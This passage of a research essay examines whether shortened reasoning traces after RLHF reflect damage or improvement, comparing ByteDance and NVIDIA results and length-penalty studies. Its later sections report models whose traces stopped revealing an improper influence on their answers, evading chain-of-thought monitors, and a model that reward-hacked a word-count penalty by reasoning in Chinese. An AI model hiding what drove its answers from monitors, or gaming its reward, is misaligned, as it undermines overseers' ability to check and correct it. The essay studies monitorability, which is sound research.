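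A large laboratory could afford twenty runs of this size. If none of them reproduced ByteDance's early collapse, the next step would be to repeat the distilled runs with PPO, using a critic and a reward model built from the distilled model. Training a merged version of the same model alongside them would then show whether merging corrects a fault in the weights or compensates for a fault elsewhere.

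## Whether shorter reasoning is damage or improvement

Responses became shorter during RLHF at both ByteDance and NVIDIA, but their researchers drew opposite conclusions. In *Balanced Actor Initialization*, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance treat the shortening as a collapse, in which the model learned to write concise responses that score well but lack depth. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA treat shorter responses as one of the main benefits of RLHF, because their models became less repetitive and more accurate.

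There is good evidence against Zheng and colleagues' assumption that length measures how much a model reasons. There is also good evidence against Wang and colleagues' assumption that benchmark accuracy would reveal anything important that the shortening removed.

### Shorter traces and higher scores

NVIDIA's RLHF stage, which used a preference reward, raised the scores of three models by 9 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench v6, 1 to 4 points on AIME 2025, and about 3 points on GPQA Diamond. Wang and colleagues also tracked reasoning length on LiveCodeBench v6 from stage to stage for the 8-billion-parameter model that can run with thinking on or off.

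| After | Reasoning length | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Long, with repetition | 56.7 | 72.8 |
| RLHF | Much shorter | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| Instruction following | A further 20% shorter | 66.7 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | Longer | 67.4 | 81.9 |
| Code | Much longer | 71.5 | 80.5 |

RLHF shortened the traces on easy, medium and hard problems, and accuracy rose on all three. The mathematics and code stages, which used verifiable rewards, then lengthened the traces again, and accuracy rose mostly on medium and hard problems. Accuracy therefore rose both when traces shrank and when they grew, which suggests that trace length does not measure reasoning.

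The later stages also show that RLHF had not destroyed the model's ability to reason at length. Hard problems benefited from longer reasoning. When NVIDIA raised the length limit to 40,000 tokens in the last part of mathematics training, accuracy on hard AIME problems rose from about 30 to 40 per cent. The traces after RLHF were more efficient but may have been too short for the hardest problems.

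### How much of the gain came from finishing

Some of the gain may have come from finishing more answers. Wang and colleagues report that, right after SFT, small and medium-sized models left 15 to 20 per cent of AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. NVIDIA tested its models with a limit of 64,000 tokens, which would leave fewer answers unfinished, but a model stuck repeating itself will reach any limit.

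If unfinished answers count as wrong, a model's score is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model would get its pre-RLHF LiveCodeBench score of 56.7 if it finished 90 per cent of its answers and got 63 per cent of those right. If it finished 99 per cent after RLHF and got 67.9 per cent of those right, its score would be 67.2. Finishing more answers would then account for 5.7 points of the gain, and higher accuracy on finished answers for the other 4.8.

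If the whole gain came from more answers finishing, more than a tenth of all answers would have to go from unfinished to correct. Very long traces usually come from hard problems, so perhaps only half of the newly finished answers would be correct. In that case, a fifth of all answers would have been unfinished before RLHF, which seems too many with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The gain on GPQA Diamond also suggests another cause, since multiple-choice science questions probably seldom need that much text. Comparing the share of unfinished answers before and after RLHF would settle the question.

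Finishing an answer is a real improvement for the user, even if the reasoning is no better than before.

### What ByteDance's model lost

In ByteDance's failed run, reasoning got shorter and the Arena-Hard score halved, but the two mathematics scores moved by less than half a point. Length is therefore not a reliable measure of reasoning, and stable mathematics scores do not rule out an important loss elsewhere. NVIDIA's traces also shrank, but its Arena-Hard scores rose by 18 to 20 points, so models whose reasoning gets shorter can differ widely in the quality of their answers.

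Different parts of the response may have shrunk. An Arena-Hard judge normally reads only the final answer, so a shorter trace lowers the score only if it makes the answer worse, while a shorter answer can lower the score directly. NVIDIA counted reasoning tokens separately, but ByteDance plotted the mean length of the whole sequence. Separate curves for the trace and the answer would show whether the model had stopped reasoning or was only writing shorter answers.

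ByteDance's long traces may also have added little mathematical ability to begin with, in which case losing them would have done little damage. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) describes an early attempt to distil the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview into two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The students wrote much longer traces with more advanced-looking reasoning, but they did worse on MATH and AIME than the instruction-tuned models. ByteDance's distilled model was also worse at mathematics than its instruction-tuned one.

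### Penalising length directly

A more direct way to find out what shortening costs is to penalise length and measure accuracy. Arora and Zanette did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, using verifiable mathematics rewards. An incorrect response earns 0, and a correct response of length $\ell$ earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right),$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct responses to the same problem. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct response of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. Even a very long correct response earns more than an incorrect one, so a policy that fully optimised this reward would lose no accuracy.

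After only 100 steps of training, $\alpha = 0.1$ had cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average MATH response from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered its accuracy by one point. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the average AIME response fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and accuracy fell by two points. The reduction was much larger on easy problems. Compared with reinforcement learning without a length penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ reduced token use by 77 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on AIME. A model that had simply lost the ability to write long traces would probably have shortened its responses on both by similar amounts.

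Responses to MATH and AIME problems also became shorter without a length penalty. Arora and Zanette suggest that this happened because the distilled models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. Some shortening in a distilled model's first reinforcement learning run is therefore not evidence of a problem.

Rapid shortening was more harmful. The strongest penalty, $\alpha = 0.4$, cut length quickly and cost more accuracy than the others, probably because the model had too little time to adapt. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, also caused a sharp drop in both length and accuracy. To see why, suppose every response to a problem is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has an advantage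 of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73,$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. A reward model that only slightly prefers short answers could therefore cause the same drop in RLHF with GRPO. This can't explain ByteDance's collapse, because those runs used PPO.

*DLER* (2025) supports the idea that accuracy losses come mainly from how the model is trained to be brief. It used the simplest penalty, a cut-off at a fixed length, on DeepSeek's distilled models of the same two sizes. This beat more complicated penalties when combined with better optimisation techniques. Training on a small dataset cut length by 55 per cent but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Selectively merging weights recovered the accuracy and still left responses 47 per cent shorter, so most of the shortening was possible without losing accuracy. This somewhat supports ByteDance's use of merging, although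 *DLER* merged after reinforcement learning and ByteDance merged before it.

### What the traces still reveal

A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly encourage a model to write down what determined that answer. NVIDIA's RLHF influenced the traces through the length limit and a penalty for mixing languages, but the reward model did not score whether a finished trace explained its answer. A model could stop mentioning an influence on its answers without losing accuracy.

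Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of loss in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards, separately under each of three forms of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length in the prompt, and a bonus for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They ran each of the three target-length models with three different targets, so the nine trained models gave 15 settings to test.

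Their first measure was faithfulness. Another model sees an original question and the trained model's answer, then predicts how the trained model will answer a similar question. It does this with and without the original trace. The score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{none}}}{1 - a_{\text{none}}},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If the trace raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it has removed a third of the errors.

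Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models answered less consistently. In one diabetes task, the original Olmo model's answers followed the patient's glucose level almost perfectly. After Olmo was trained to follow target lengths and given a medium target, its traces still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed it reliably. Faithfulness on that task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent, a change that a mathematics benchmark could easily miss.

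The hard limit, however, cut traces by 42 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 29 per cent on Olmo without reducing faithfulness. Of the three methods, the hard limit is the closest to NVIDIA's RLHF, which also put pressure mainly on responses that reached a limit.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, which is whether another model can tell from the trace that something improper influenced the answer. In one test, they added to medical questions a sentence suggesting that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option. Most of the trained models lost little monitorability, but the shortest target length lowered the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.2 on all three. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the suggestion. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned it as confirmation of its own clinical argument, which hid its influence just as well. When the influence was a user's political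 views or other preferences, even very short traces usually revealed it.

The size of the loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo with the shortest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with the hard limit, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. A sharp drop in trace length is therefore more worrying than traces that are naturally short.

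Other evidence on length is mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which developed the test that Lewis-Lim and colleagues adapted, found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for writing more reasoning and found no improvement in monitorability on safety benchmarks. Its own method, which strengthens the connection between the trace and the model's final action, improved monitorability on those benchmarks while making traces shorter.

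Lewis-Lim and colleagues also review earlier work with conflicting findings on length penalties. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect. In MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, models learned to avoid a penalty on word count by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese is written without spaces between words. A falling length curve can therefore result from reward hacking even when the amount of reasoning hasn't changed.

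OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives another reason not to rely on accuracy. OpenAI studied how well models can reason without writing a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more capable models will become harder to monitor.

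If a model can solve a problem without writing out its work, a shorter trace may not reduce its accuracy, but it gives anyone monitoring the model less information. This is probably a smaller concern for small distilled models than for the largest ones. The finding about control may be more relevant to small distilled models, because they are trained on model-generated text and then undergo reinforcement learning during RLHF. None of these studies tested whether a distilled model's traces stay informative when it goes through RLHF.

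### A test that separates the cases

Researchers could distinguish damage from improvement by comparing the checkpoints before and after RLHF at equal token budgets. They would sample many responses to each problem with a limit of 64,000 tokens, then use those responses to calculate the scores under limits of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. This needs no extra sampling, because a response that finishes in 6,000 tokens would also finish under any higher limit.

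The results on hard problems matter most. The researchers should use a third model to decide which problems are hard. If they picked the problems on which the first checkpoint happened to score badly, its score would probably rise on a second attempt even without training, and they would wrongly attribute the gain to RLHF.

| What RLHF did | Hard problems, small budget | Hard problems, large budget | Length after further training on hard problems |
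|---|---|---|---|
| Removed repetition and improved reasoning | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy | Grows where it helps |
| Only helped the model finish sooner | Higher accuracy | About the same | Grows where it helps |
| Damaged long reasoning | Similar or higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | Stays short, or grows without better accuracy |

The large budget has to be big enough for the first checkpoint to finish nearly all its answers. Otherwise, a model that merely finishes sooner will still look better at reasoning.

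How fast the length falls is weaker evidence. A model needs some training to learn which steps it can leave out, so a steep fall within the first few updates is suspicious. But a fast fall can also be harmless, because a model can quickly stop repeating itself. In NVIDIA's mathematics training, the share of unfinished responses fell from between 30 and 50 per cent to about 15 per cent in roughly 100 steps, and the models went on to improve.

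NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model passes the recovery test, since its traces grew again in later stages and its accuracy rose. ByteDance's unmerged model never regained its length in 3,000 steps, but it was still training on a preference reward that may not have favored longer traces. A fairer test would be to train the collapsed checkpoint on hard mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and a generous length limit. If its trace length and accuracy both recovered, that would show RLHF had shortened the model's traces without destroying its ability to reason.

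These tests would still miss a loss of monitorability. Researchers could detect one by adding misleading suggestions to some questions, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did, and checking whether another model can still spot the suggestions' influence in the traces after RLHF.
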